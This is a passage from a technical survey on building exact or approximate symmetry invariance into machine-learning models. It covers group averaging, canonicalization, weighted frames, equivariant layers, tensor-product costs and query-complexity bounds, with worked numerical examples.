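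The penalty that gave Wiedemann and colleagues only 2 clean runs out of 100 was of this sharp kind. In their problem it is zero wherever the slope is already positive, so fitting the data can make the function violate the constraint again, and training corrects this only afterwards. When they removed the data from a related problem, the penalty reached a valid solution within about 2,000 steps and the weights stopped changing. They also trained a second network, whose output can only be positive, as a target for the slope, and all 100 runs were clean. They still recommend building the constraint into the architecture where that is possible, because checking the function at some points does not guarantee that it satisfies the constraint between them.

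### Sharing the weight removes the constraint

The two-weight predictor can also be written with one weight, as f(x) = s(x1 + x2). Every value of s gives an invariant function, so no constraint is needed. The optimiser does not update d, which stays at zero whatever the noise in the data or the step size. Layers with shared weights extend this idea to whole networks. Only rounding error remains, because adding several numbers in a different order on a computer can change the last digit.

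*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) measures how well built-in symmetry survives training. The models predict how a scene changes after an action, such as pushing a block in a simulator or moving a cloud of points in three dimensions. If the scene and the action rotate, the prediction should rotate with them, and the error is the largest deviation from this. After training, the models with built-in symmetry had errors between about 0.0000005 and 0.00002. Ordinary networks with 4.5 to 7.4 times as many weights, trained on the same data without rotated copies, had errors from 0.25 to about 5.

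Those ordinary networks did not start out symmetric, so the comparison doesn't show whether training preserves a symmetry that is present only at the start. Wang tested that separately on a single linear layer that maps two three-dimensional vectors to two others. The layer has 36 free weights, and the equivariant settings form a 4-dimensional subspace. Both the starting weights and the true relation were equivariant, but the labels contained some noise. Without a constraint, the trained layer ended at a distance of 0.0052 from the subspace with plain gradient descent and 0.015 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. With the symmetry built in, the distance was exactly zero under both. The drift is small, but this was one layer with a perfectly symmetric target.

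### Learned invariance away from the training data

Wang trained the models on a limited range of orientations and then rotated the test data. The models with built-in symmetry had the same error at every orientation. For the ordinary networks, the error at the worst unseen orientation was typically 13 times the error at familiar ones in the block-pushing task, and 17 times in the three-dimensional one. The result was similar on recorded movements of real robot arms. Both kinds of model had nearly the same error on the original recordings (0.003 and 0.004), but random rotations multiplied the ordinary network's error by 11 and left the symmetric model's unchanged. Training the ordinary networks on rotated copies from the whole group cut the factor to between 1.06 and 1.46. The symmetric models' error was not always low. In one three-dimensional test it was 0.43 at every orientation, on a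 scale where 1 is the error of predicting that nothing moves.

Training on rotated copies helps a network handle new orientations, but the invariance it learns can still fail when inputs become unfamiliar in other ways. In 2023 experiments by Moskalev and colleagues, learned invariance broke down as images of digits were blended into images of clothing. They also examined which pixels influenced the decisions of the network trained on rotated copies, and found that it used different features for each orientation of the same digit, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the same features. The network had learned to classify all four orientations correctly without using the same features for each, so nothing ensured that its four answers would still agree once the images changed.

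They also trained a network with a penalty on the squared change in its raw scores. This reduced the violation from 98.6 to 0.02, raised the feature score to 0.95, and kept the violation low even when the images changed a lot. But accuracy fell from 94.0% to 87.9% on rotated digits and from 96.2% to 93.1% for sideways shifts.

Their explanation is that a network can lower the penalty by responding less to every change in its input, including changes that matter. They proved that minimising the violation in a linear network never increases the network's greatest sensitivity to its input, and they measured markedly lower sensitivity in the penalised networks. Similarly, reducing the violation in the predictor v(u1·x1 + u2·x2) also shrank v.

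## What does it cost to build invariance in exactly?

Several constructions make a predictor invariant whatever its weights are, so training cannot break the constraint. Some transform the input and leave the network unchanged, while others restrict the network's layers. They are exact apart from rounding error, but they take more computing time, make the predictor discontinuous, or reduce its expressive power (the range of functions that a network of a given size can represent).

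### Averaging over every transformation

Group averaging, the mean of f(gx) over all g in G, works with any predictor f, including a pretrained network. If f is continuous, so is the average.

Each prediction requires |G| evaluations. Quarter turns need only 4, which is manageable, but the orderings of ten items need 3,628,800, which take about an hour at one millisecond each. Adding an eleventh item raises that to about eleven hours.

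For rotations by any angle, a computer approximates the integral with a finite set of angles. Averaging over 36 evenly spaced angles guarantees invariance only to rotations by multiples of 10 degrees. If the angles are drawn at random, two rotated versions of the same input get different samples and therefore slightly different outputs. No smaller fixed set of transformations gives exact invariance for every f, but a smaller set that depends on the input can.

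### One representative per orbit

Canonicalization takes this idea furthest by moving each input to one chosen representative of its orbit and evaluating f once. For a list of numbers, the representative can be the sorted list. The lists (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3), so f returns the same output for both. Sorting ten numbers takes a few dozen comparisons, which is negligible next to running a neural network.

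Sorting numbers is also continuous. If each number changes by at most 0.01, so does each entry of the sorted list. Two numbers are equal at the moment they change order, so the sorted list doesn't jump.

For some groups, most of the computation goes into finding the representative. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2024) deals with equations from physics whose symmetries are often known only through their infinitesimal transformations. The method assigns an energy to every version of an input and searches the orbit for the version with the lowest energy. This works with existing trained models, but each prediction requires solving an optimisation problem. The result is exactly invariant only if the search reaches the same version from every starting point.

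### Why the representative sometimes has to jump

Points in the plane are harder to sort than numbers. One rule is to sort them by their horizontal coordinate and use the vertical coordinate to break ties. Under this rule, the points (0, 0) and (0.01, 5) are in sorted order, but moving the second point slightly left, to (−0.01, 5), puts it first. If f returns the vertical coordinate of the first point in the sorted list, its output jumps from 0 to 5, even though f is continuous.

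*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that no rule for choosing a representative is continuous for reordering two or more points in two or more dimensions, or for rotating n points in d dimensions when n ≥ d ≥ 2. With fewer points than dimensions, a continuous rule does exist for rotations.

Their proof for rotations uses algebraic topology, but a rod is enough to show the problem for reordering. Suppose there is a point at each end, and a continuous rule determines which point to list first. As the rod turns through 180 degrees, its ends stay a rod's length apart, so the rule cannot switch ends without a jump and must list the same end first throughout. After the half turn, the points occupy the same two positions, but the ends have traded places. Because the rule depends only on the positions, it must list the same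 position first as it did at the start, and that position now holds the other end. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

A rule that rotates each object to a standard orientation is unstable when the object is nearly symmetric. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) describes an almost perfect sphere with a tiny dent. The rule turns the sphere so that the dent faces a fixed direction. Filling the dent and making another elsewhere hardly changes the shape, but the rule then turns the sphere by a completely different angle.

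Dym and colleagues also showed that if the representative jumps, some continuous f becomes discontinuous. A trained f might give matching outputs on both sides of the jump, but this isn't guaranteed. This is a serious problem for models of molecular energy, because the force on an atom comes from the slope of the energy as the atom moves, and the slope is undefined at a jump. Dym and colleagues found such jumps in a trained canonicalization system for point clouds. Lippmann and Hamprecht, however, report that in practice, coordinate axes computed separately for each atom are typically robust to random disturbances, particularly after training on noisy data. Other methods allow jumps. *LexiCan* (2026), for example, gives an exact representative for every point cloud, including symmetric ones, but not a continuous one.

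### Averaging over a few members, with weights

Averaging over a frame is a compromise between averaging over the whole group and choosing one representative. A frame is a set F(x) of group members that depends on the input x and satisfies F(gx) = gF(x) for every g in the group. The predictor averages f(h⁻¹x) over the members h of F(x), where h⁻¹ undoes h. Replacing x with gx replaces each h with gh, and (gh)⁻¹gx = h⁻¹x. So f receives the same inputs as before, and the average is exactly invariant.

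For example, one can rotate a cloud of points in the plane until its longest direction is horizontal. Two rotations do this, half a turn apart, and averaging the predictor's output over both avoids an arbitrary choice between them. But if the cloud is nearly as wide as it is long, a small change in the points can still make a different direction the longest, and the average jumps.

Dym and colleagues proved that for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions, the only ordinary frame that always preserves continuity is the whole group, which means averaging over every ordering. For rotations of two or more points in the plane, no finite ordinary frame does.

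They fix this by giving the members unequal weights that fall to zero wherever a representative is about to jump. For reordering, the weighted frame sorts the points along several directions and weights each direction in proportion to the smallest gap between any two points along it. When two points are about to trade places along a direction, that gap is close to zero, so the ordering gets almost no weight.

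In the example above, two directions, horizontal and vertical, are enough. With the second point at (−0.01, 5), the horizontal gap is 0.01 and the vertical gap is 5, so the horizontal ordering gets a weight of 0.01/5.01, or about 0.002. That ordering gives an output of 5 and the vertical one gives 0, so the weighted average is about 0.01. With the second point at (0.01, 5), both orderings give 0, so the output changes by about 0.01 between the two positions instead of jumping by 5.

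For rotations in the plane, the weighted frame rotates each point in turn onto the positive horizontal axis. Points close to the centre get no weight, because their angle is poorly defined. The table compares the number of evaluations of f for ten distinct points in the plane.

| Method | Reordering | Rotation | Preserves continuity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group averaging | 3,628,800 | infinitely many | yes |
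| Canonicalization | 1 | 1 | no |
| Smallest continuous frame without weights | 3,628,800 | infinitely many | yes |
| Weighted frame | at most 18 | at most 10 | yes |

The number of evaluations grows with the dimension and as the inputs become more general. Rotating ten points in three dimensions takes up to 90 evaluations. If points in the plane may coincide, the 18 directions are no longer enough, and Dym and colleagues use every ordering that some direction produces. There are at most 90 such orderings, because each of the 45 pairs changes order twice as the direction makes a full turn.

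In tests on MNIST digits, each turned into 100 points in random order, a plain network classified 25.5% correctly. Sorting the points horizontally raised this to 85.6%. The two kinds of weighted frame reached 88.4% and 88.7% when the network averaged 25 randomly drawn orderings per digit, but only about 75% with one ordering, which is worse than plain sorting. Averaging 25 random orderings from the full group gave 22.6%. The best results came from sampling the weighted frames, which makes the invariance approximate again. The exact weighted average for 100 distinct points could take up to 198 evaluations.

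### A linear equation for each layer

The other family of methods builds the symmetry into the network's layers. Consider a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Let the matrix P_g describe how g transforms the input, and let Q_g describe how it transforms the output. The layer is equivariant if

W P_g x = Q_g W x for every x and every g in G.

Since this holds for every x, the matrices themselves must be equal:

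W P_g = Q_g W for every g in G.

This is a set of linear equations in the entries of W, and a designer can solve it before training begins. Training then adjusts only the coordinates within the subspace of solutions.

As with invariance itself, it is enough to impose the equation for a set of generators. If W satisfies it for g and h, then

W P_g P_h = Q_g W P_h = Q_g Q_h W,

so W also satisfies it for the combination gh. Multiplying the equation for g by the inverse matrices on both sides gives the equation for the transformation that undoes g. For the orderings of ten items, two generators therefore replace 3,628,800 matrix equations. If the layer has ten inputs and ten outputs, the solution has one weight for all the diagonal entries of W and one for all the others, so 2 free weights remain out of 100.

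Quarter turns of a 2 × 2 image make a good small case. Number the pixels 1 to 4 clockwise, so that a turn moves each value to the next pixel and the fourth value to the first. The group has one generator, the 90-degree turn P. If the output is also a 2 × 2 image, the condition is WP = PW. This says that moving one row down and one column right in W, wrapping around at the edges, never changes the entry. The rows of W are therefore

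(k1, k2, k3, k4), (k4, k1, k2, k3), (k3, k4, k1, k2), (k2, k3, k4, k1),

with 4 free weights instead of 16.

If the layer must be invariant rather than equivariant, its output is a single number that stays fixed, so its row of weights w must satisfy wP = w. All four weights must then be equal, so the layer can only compute a multiple of the sum of the pixels. It cannot distinguish two bright pixels side by side, (1, 1, 0, 0), from two on a diagonal, (1, 0, 1, 0).

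An equivariant layer before the sum solves this. With k1 = 1, k2 = −1 and the other two weights set to zero, each output is a pixel minus the next one. Applying ReLU and summing the results gives 1 for the side-by-side pattern and 2 for the diagonal one, and rotating either pattern doesn't change its total. This is why designers usually keep the hidden layers equivariant and make only the last step invariant.

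### Group convolutions

The 2 × 2 layer is a small group convolution, which applies the same filter in every pose. On a full-sized image, the first layer applies each filter in all |G| orientations and stores one map of the results per orientation. Rotating the image rotates these maps and changes which orientation each belongs to. Later layers combine the maps according to their relative orientation, so their outputs change in the same way when the image rotates. A final average over orientations and positions makes the output invariant.

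Sharing weights leaves fewer weights to learn but does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. With quarter turns, each filter produces four maps instead of one. In the next layer, each of the four output orientations uses all four input orientations, making 16 combinations. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that finer sets of rotations use more time and memory. In three dimensions, the choice is also limited. Apart from groups whose rotations essentially stay in a plane, the only finite rotation groups are those of the Platonic solids, and the largest has 60 members. A network built on that group is not guaranteed to be invariant to the rotations in between.

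Steerable networks handle continuous rotations by describing how a feature varies with angle as a combination of waves of different frequencies. In the plane, rotation changes only the phase of each wave. Standard steerable layers compute interactions between every input frequency and every output frequency, so computation grows with the number of input frequencies times the number of output frequencies. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (Karella, Allen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the waves' strengths and relative phases to convert them into rotation-invariant numbers immediately at each position, so computation grows in proportion to the number of waves.

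On a set of electron-microscope images, their network took 98 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 227 seconds for a steerable network, and was nearly as accurate (87.0% compared with 87.3%). Individual layers ran up to 14 times faster. Both methods are exact for continuous images, but rotating a grid of pixels by an arbitrary angle requires interpolation, so the invariance there is only approximate.

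### Rotations in three dimensions

A network that receives only distances and angles is exactly invariant to rotation, but Lippmann and Hamprecht note that it cannot pass directions from one atom to another. Many models of molecules therefore give each atom features of several degrees. A feature of degree 0 is a single number, a feature of degree 1 is a vector with three components, and a feature of degree l has 2l + 1 components that rotate together. One feature of every degree from 0 to L takes (L + 1)² numbers per atom, or 16 for L = 3.

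An equivariant linear layer can mix features of the same degree but cannot turn an arrow into a single number. To combine different degrees, networks multiply features using a tensor product. The tensor product of two arrows has nine numbers, which split into a dot product (one number), a cross product (three) and a feature of degree 2 (five). The outputs have known degrees, so the network remains exactly equivariant.

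Calculating this operation directly takes about L⁶ steps, because there are about L³ ways to choose two input degrees and an output degree, and each takes about L³ steps. Doubling L multiplies the number of steps by 64. Xie, Daigavane and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Price of Freedom* that skipping the terms that are always zero reduces the total to L⁵. No method can compute the complete product in fewer than about L⁴ steps, because the output contains that many numbers.

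Some published methods need only L³ steps, but they compute less. The Gaunt tensor product, for example, treats each set of features as a function on a sphere and multiplies the functions point by point. It cannot compute cross products, because swapping the two functions leaves the result unchanged, while swapping two vectors reverses their cross product. Xie and colleagues showed that it fails a simple test of telling three-dimensional shapes from their mirror images. They concluded that most of the reported speedups come from losing expressive power in this way. In 2026 they published the first complete method that is faster for large L, in *Asymptotically Fast Clebsch-Gordan Tensor Products with Vector Spherical Harmonics*, which takes about L⁴ log² L steps.

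One shortcut reduces the computation without losing anything. In most molecular models, one of the two inputs to the tensor product describes the direction from one atom to another. Rotating the coordinates so that this direction lies along an axis makes most of the terms zero, and the computation falls to order L³. According to *EquiformerV3* (2026), the computation required for tensor products had limited the degree of the features in the first Equiformer, a transformer for molecules, and its successor adopted this shortcut to use higher degrees.

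These exponents matter less in practice, because most models of atoms use L = 2 or 3. Peltre, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *E3J*, wrote optimised code for the complete product and found it 2 to 4 times faster than the Gaunt product for L up to 3. The Gaunt product overtook it only at L = 5 or 6, though they had optimised their own code more heavily. On an Nvidia H100 chip, their code used 81% of the available memory bandwidth, so at these sizes the chip spends its time moving numbers rather than multiplying them. In a simulation of water with MACE, a widely used model of atomic forces, their code was 34% faster than Nvidia's own library and twice as fast as the best open-source alternative. It could simulate up to 64,000 atoms before the chip ran out of memory.

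Other recent work also tries to move less data. *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces* (2026) reports a 2.39-fold speedup from storing numbers at lower precision. *FACTO* (2026) keeps the learned features and most of the mixing on individual atoms instead of on pairs of atoms, which are far more numerous. It runs substantially faster than existing equivariant models of atomic forces. The exponent still matters in applications with signals on a whole sphere, such as meteorology, because they use much larger values of L. *Spin Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2026) gives a number of operations that scales as L³ for each field on the sphere, compared with L⁴ for a convolution over all three-dimensional rotations.

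Canonicalization avoids tensor products with the directions between atoms. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2025) gives each atom its own coordinate axes, computed from the atoms around it, and converts messages from one set of axes to another. On the QM9 molecules, its models ran at 3.3 to 4.5 iterations per second, compared with 0.8 for Equiformer, but their errors were somewhat larger. For the energy of the highest occupied electron level, the errors were 19 to 21 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with 14 for Equiformer. The axes can also jump, for the same reason as with the dented sphere.

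### What a network of fixed size can represent

Requiring equivariance can also make a network less expressive. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation via the Lens of Expressive Power* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons: unconstrained networks, networks whose overall output is invariant, and networks that are also equivariant at every layer. Each kind is a special case of the one before, so it can do no better than that one at the same size.

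Their example has two inputs, a and b, and a group of four transformations: doing nothing, swapping the inputs, changing both signs, and doing both. The target is the largest of |a|, |b| and |a − b|, which none of these transformations changes. Three neurons compute it exactly:

ReLU(a) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a).

This network is invariant, but its hidden layer is not equivariant. For the input (2, 1), the three neurons give 2, 0 and 0. For (−2, −1), they give 0, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 2, but one is not a rearrangement of the other. In a network that is equivariant at every layer, a transformation can only permute the hidden neurons, apart from rescaling them. Changing the signs turns ReLU(a) into ReLU(−a), so the network needs a neuron for each. The same goes for b and for b − a, which makes six neurons:

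½[ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) + ReLU(−b) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(a − b)].

Requiring the overall output to be invariant can also worsen the fit. A single neuron computes a multiple of ReLU(u·a + v·b), which is zero for at least one of (a, b) and (−a, −b). An invariant network must give the same output for both, so with one neuron it can only output zero everywhere. An unconstrained neuron such as ReLU(a) fits the target better than zero does whenever positive values of a occur.

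A larger network makes up for these losses. Chen and colleagues proved that a layerwise equivariant network with at most twice as many neurons can represent every function that an invariant network of this type can. Matching an unconstrained network may take |G| times as many neurons. The construction makes |G| transformed copies of every neuron and averages them, which is group averaging inside the layer. If the input distribution and the target are both symmetric, the larger network's squared error is no greater than the unconstrained network's.

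The copies share their weights, so the larger network doesn't have more weights to learn. In the example, the equivariant network with six neurons has 5 adjustable numbers, while an unconstrained network with three neurons has 9. But a computer still has to evaluate all the copies, and for large groups the |G|-fold construction is as impractical as group averaging.

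## Is exact invariance inherently more expensive than approximate invariance?

Averaging a predictor over all orderings of ten items takes 3,628,800 evaluations, but a few hundred are enough if a small violation of invariance is acceptable. This gap applies only to methods that evaluate a finished predictor on transformed inputs and combine the outputs. Methods that use the predictor's internal structure can be exactly invariant with far less computation.

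### Counting queries

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, compare the two costs using a measure they call averaging complexity. They treat the predictor f as a black box. Nobody can read its weights or retrain it, but one can ask for the transformed function f(gx) for any g in G, and each request counts as one query. The result must be a weighted sum of the answers,

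sum of ω(g)·f(gx) over the chosen g,

where the weights ω(g) add up to 1. The weights may be negative, but they must be the same for every input x and for every f in a given class of functions. The averaging complexity is the smallest number of queries that achieves the desired invariance for the whole class. The weighted frames of Dym and colleagues choose different orderings for different inputs, so they fall outside this definition. That is how they can manage with 18 evaluations for ten points in the plane.

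The violation here is the squared difference between f(x) and f(gx), averaged over all inputs and all g. If the input distribution is invariant, this equals 2E[h²], where f = f̄ + h, f̄ is the invariant part of f, and h is the remainder. A weighted sum changes only h. Approximate invariance with factor ε means that the weighted sum reduces the violation of every function in the class to at most ε times its original value.

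In the two-weight example, f(x) = s(x1 + x2) + d(x1 − x2). Giving the identity a weight of 0.6 and the swap a weight of 0.4 replaces d with (0.6 − 0.4)d = 0.2d. This reduces the violation to 4% of its original value, and only equal weights remove it completely.

A stricter definition requires the bound to hold for each g instead of on average. This makes little difference, because if a weighted sum reduces the average violation to at most ε times its original value, the violation for every g is at most 4ε times the original average.

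### Why exactness takes the whole group

Quarter turns of a 2 × 2 image show why averaging over only part of the group fails. With the pixels numbered clockwise as before, any linear function of them is a combination of their sum, which is invariant, and three other patterns: x1 − x3, x2 − x4 and x1 − x2 + x3 − x4. Averaging over only the rotations by 0 and 180 degrees cancels x1 − x3 and x2 − x4, because the half turn reverses their signs. But it leaves x1 − x2 + x3 − x4 unchanged, even though a quarter turn reverses the sign of that pattern. Removing all three patterns requires averaging over all four rotations with equal weights.

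The general proof uses Fourier analysis on groups, which splits a class of functions into patterns like these. A weighted sum multiplies each pattern by a number or a small matrix, called a Fourier component of the weights. For the swap, the component was 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Exact invariance requires the component to be zero for every non-invariant pattern in the class.

The components for all possible patterns contain |G| numbers in total, and these uniquely determine the |G| weights. The component for invariant functions is 1, because the weights add up to 1. If all the others are zero, every transformation must have weight 1/|G|, which takes |G| queries.

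This argument needs a class of functions that contains every possible pattern. Tahmasebi and Weber show that multiplying simple functions together eventually produces such a class. For ten numbers in any order, polynomials of degree up to 54 are enough, and Tahmasebi and colleagues, in their 2026 work on data augmentation, put the figure at 45. Simpler classes need far fewer queries. For linear functions of ten numbers, exact invariance takes only the ten orderings that move every number along by the same number of places, from 0 to 9, with those at the end returning to the front. Each number then occupies each position once, so every coefficient becomes the mean of all ten coefficients.

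### Why a few hundred queries come close

For approximate invariance, Tahmasebi and Weber choose a set S of transformations at random and weight them equally. Each non-invariant pattern's component is then a mean of random matrices whose average over the whole group is zero. They nearly cancel, much as the heads and tails in a long run of coin flips nearly balance. The chance that the square of a component exceeds ε falls exponentially as |S| grows. Adding up these chances over all patterns gives a total of at most

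2|G| · exp(−3ε|S|/8).

Once this is below 1, at least one set of that size must work for every function in the class, however rich the class is. That happens when

|S| > (8/3) · ln(2|G|)/ε,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The cost therefore grows as log|G|/ε instead of |G|.

For ten items and ε = 0.1, ln(2 × 3,628,800) is about 15.8, so 422 queries are enough. A randomly chosen set of 545 queries works at least 99% of the time. An eleventh item makes the group eleven times larger but adds about 64 queries.

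Because ε applies to the squared violation, ε = 0.1 reduces the typical change in the output only to about a third of its original size. Reducing it to a tenth requires ε = 0.01 and about 4,200 queries. Once it has to shrink to about 0.3%, the bound exceeds the 3,628,800 queries needed to average over all orderings. The exponential saving therefore holds for a fixed ε and a growing group.

Much of this computation is needed to cover every function in the class at once. For a single predictor chosen before the transformations are randomly drawn, Tahmasebi and colleagues calculate that averaging over |S| transformations divides E[h²] by |S|, on average over the draws. Averaging over ten random orderings therefore reduces the violation to a tenth on average, whatever the size of the group.

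For some groups, the logarithm is unavoidable. Changing the signs of 20 numbers independently gives a group of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 transformations, and fewer than 20 of them cannot generate the whole group. Some functions are then invariant to all the chosen transformations but not to the whole group, and averaging does not reduce their violation. At least log₂|G| = 20 queries are therefore necessary. For reorderings, which two transformations can generate, the same argument shows only that at least two queries are necessary.

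Tahmasebi and Weber tested random averaging on this group of sign changes. They trained a small ReLU network on 50,000 examples whose labels depended only on the absolute values of the 20 inputs, then averaged its predictions over random sets of 1 to 1,024 sign changes. The first 32 sign changes gave most of the improvement in test loss. This matches the rule for a single predictor, under which averaging over 32 random transformations leaves only about 3% of E[h²]. The experiment used only one group, so it does not test how the computation needed grows with |G|.

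A logarithmic number of random transformations is enough partly because the violation is averaged over inputs. A guarantee at a particular input, for every function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, generally requires on the order of |G| random transformations again.

### Full accuracy arrives before exactness

If the goal is accuracy rather than invariance itself, even fewer transformations may be enough. Tahmasebi and colleagues studied this for data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of each example to the training data. They fit a combination of r fixed functions and estimate each coefficient as an average over n training examples. Let r_inv be the dimension of the invariant part of the class, which is the number of coefficients needed to describe an invariant function.

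Each estimated coefficient has a squared error of order 1/n, so the total error without augmentation is of order r/n. If the true relation is invariant, the non-invariant part of the fit is pure noise. For this estimator, augmenting the data with a set S of transformations has the same effect as averaging the fitted function over S. With random transformations, this leaves the invariant part alone and divides the noise in the rest by |S|. The error is then of order

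r_inv/n + r/(n|S|).

Once |S| reaches r/r_inv, the second term is no larger than the first, so adding more transformations can reduce the error only by a constant factor. This threshold doesn't depend on n or on the size of the group, whereas Tahmasebi and Weber's earlier bound for regression required the number of transformations to grow with n.

The threshold can be low for polynomials. Every polynomial of degree 2 that is invariant to reordering is a combination of four functions: a constant, the sum of the inputs, the square of that sum, and the sum of the squares. *Invariant Kernels* (Díaz, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2025) points out that this number depends only on the degree, provided there are at least as many inputs as the degree. For degrees 1, 2 and 3, it is 2, 4 and 7. The table applies these counts to ten inputs.

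| Degree up to | r | r_inv | Random orderings for full accuracy (r/r_inv) | Weighted orderings for exact invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 6 | at most 82 |
| 2 | 66 | 4 | 17 | at most 1,307 |
| 3 | 286 | 7 | 41 | at most 8,228 |

"Full accuracy" here means matching full augmentation up to a constant factor. The threshold can still grow with the number of inputs, because r grows with it. For 100 inputs and degree 2, the threshold is about 1,290, compared with about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings.

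The threshold applies to the average error over random choices of S. Reusing a single draw of S for every invariant target, including targets chosen after seeing S, requires more transformations, but the increase is at most a factor of order log(min(r, |G|)).

The last column of the table comes from allowing unequal weights. Tahmasebi and colleagues represent each transformation as a point with D coordinates, where D is the total number of entries in the matrices for the non-invariant patterns in the class. The mean of all |G| points is the origin. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted mean of points in D dimensions is also a weighted mean of at most D + 1 of them. So some set of at most D + 1 transformations, with suitable weights, gives exact invariance. If the class contains every possible pattern, D + 1 equals |G|, so the bound doesn't reduce the number of transformations.

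Carathéodory's theorem does not guarantee that an equally weighted set of this size exists, but special sets can be smaller than the bound. For degree 1, the ten shifts are enough. For degree 3, a known group of 720 orderings of ten items contains exactly one ordering for each way of placing any three given items. Since each term of a cubic polynomial contains at most three of the inputs, averaging over these 720 orderings gives the same result as averaging over all 3,628,800.

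These results apply to estimators that depend linearly on the labels. Training a neural network on augmented data differs from averaging a trained network, so the thresholds do not carry over directly.

### Looking inside the function

The lower bounds count evaluations of a function that nobody can inspect. If its formula is known, the exact average can be cheap. Take f(x) = x1·x2 for a list of ten numbers. Its average over all orderings is the mean product of two different items, which is

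((sum of the items)² − (sum of their squares))/90.

This takes a few dozen arithmetic operations instead of 3,628,800 evaluations of f.

Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, apply the same idea to kernel regression on spaces such as spheres. Averaging the kernel over the group makes the fit invariant, but takes on the order of n²|G| steps for n examples and a group of size |G|. Their method avoids enumerating the group's elements.

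1. Impose invariance only for generators. A finite group never needs more than log₂|G| of them, because each new generator at least doubles the number of transformations within reach.
2. Write the predictor as a sum of waves. On a circle these are cos kθ and sin kθ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and other smooth spaces have their own versions. A transformation that preserves distances turns each wave into a combination of waves with the same frequency. For each frequency, invariance is therefore a linear equation Mc = c for each generator, where c lists the coefficients and the matrix M describes the generator's effect on them.
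3. Estimate the coefficients as averages over the data, and drop the high frequencies.
4. For each remaining frequency, find the coefficients closest to the estimates that satisfy the equations exactly. This is a convex quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance subject to linear equations, and it has a closed-form solution.

Quarter turns of a circle have one generator, which rotates the pair of coefficients for frequency k by k × 90 degrees. A nonzero pair can stay fixed only if k is a multiple of 4, so the method keeps the estimates for frequencies 0, 4, 8 and so on, and sets the others to zero.

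Averaging the fit from step 3 over the whole group would give the same function, because both methods find the closest invariant function. Soleymani and colleagues compute it with linear algebra on the coefficients, without |G| evaluations.

The running time depends on how smooth the true relation is. If it has as many square-integrable derivatives as the space has dimensions, the method needs about n^(1/3) waves for n examples, or 100 for a million. The time then grows as n·log³|G| + n^(4/3), compared with n³ for ordinary kernel regression. Even with exact invariance, the error falls at the same rate as in ordinary kernel regression. In a test with ten inputs and 1,024 sign changes, the two methods had test errors of the same order, but only the new method was invariant.

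To use the method, one must be able to evaluate each wave at any point in the input space and calculate how each generator mixes the waves. The stated running time excludes both operations. That is reasonable for spheres and tori (doughnut-shaped spaces and their higher-dimensional versions) when only low frequencies matter, but photographs have no comparably simple set of waves. The theorem also assumes that the relation has more square-integrable derivatives than half the dimension of the space, which is a strong condition in high dimensions.

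Díaz and colleagues speed up polynomial kernels on lists in another way, by expressing the kernel through a few invariant quantities, such as the sum of the items and the sum of the products of all pairs. For a fixed degree, the time to evaluate an exactly invariant kernel then grows linearly with the length of the list. The method requires a table of coefficients that may be difficult to work out, and it is not clear how to find quantities that are as quick to compute for every group.

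### Knowing the symmetry does not make learning easy

Even when enforcing exact invariance takes little computation, finding the right invariant function can be intractable. Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024) proved this for several kinds of network in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, using a model of learning that covers gradient descent on squared error. In each query, the learner chooses a function q and receives the average of q(x)·y over the data distribution, with a small error, rather than seeing individual examples. The gradient of the squared error depends on the labels only through averages of this kind, one for each weight. If learning requires an enormous number of these queries, gradient descent needs an enormous number of steps or extremely precise gradients.

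How much a symmetry helps depends on how many orbits it leaves. If a yes-or-no function of 100 bits is invariant to reordering, it depends only on the number of ones, so there are 101 orbits. If it is invariant only to cyclic shifts, more than 10²⁸ orbits remain, because the group has just 100 members. For cyclic shifts, Kiani and colleagues' lower bound on the number of queries is also of order 10²⁸, even if the learner may ask for averages of any function of x and y. For reordering, the bound is only about 10.

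In the worst case, the functions computed by small invariant networks are no easier to learn than arbitrary invariant functions. Kiani and colleagues proved lower bounds for learning graph networks, which are invariant to relabelling a graph's nodes. The bounds are exponential in a power of either the number of nodes or the number of features per node, and the bound for features holds even with one hidden layer. They proved similar bounds for convolutional networks, which are invariant to shifts. They also showed that deciding whether a simple graph network can correctly classify a given fraction of a dataset is NP-hard.

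Small experiments agreed with the theory. One used a hard function that counts the nodes with certain numbers of links and outputs whether the total is odd or even. A graph network with more weights than necessary could not fit even its 225 training graphs of 15 nodes each. On another hard function, a convolutional network fitted its 500 training examples but failed on new ones.

These worst-case results concern functions designed to be difficult, and the relations people want to learn may be much easier. The results are also consistent with the polynomial-time method for kernel regression. That method runs in time polynomial in the number of examples, but the number it needs depends on the smoothness of the target, and a rapidly varying function may require a great many.

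The difficulty also depends on the learning algorithm. Kiani and colleagues give the example of polynomials in the absolute values of n inputs, which are invariant to sign changes. If such a polynomial has only a few terms and a degree m of at most about log n, gradient descent on squared error needs at least on the order of nᵐ queries. A different algorithm, which can also query other functions of the label, needs only about n² log n queries for each term.

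## How does allowing a small violation make the problem solvable?

Gradient descent rarely finds weights that are exactly invariant, but it can reach the region around them. The usual relaxation therefore replaces the equation f(x) = f(T(x, e)) with a limit on how much the two sides may differ on average. The optimiser can then also adjust how heavily it penalises the violation during training, with some guarantees about the result.

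### From an equation to a tolerance

Robey and colleagues replace the equation for each condition e with an inequality:

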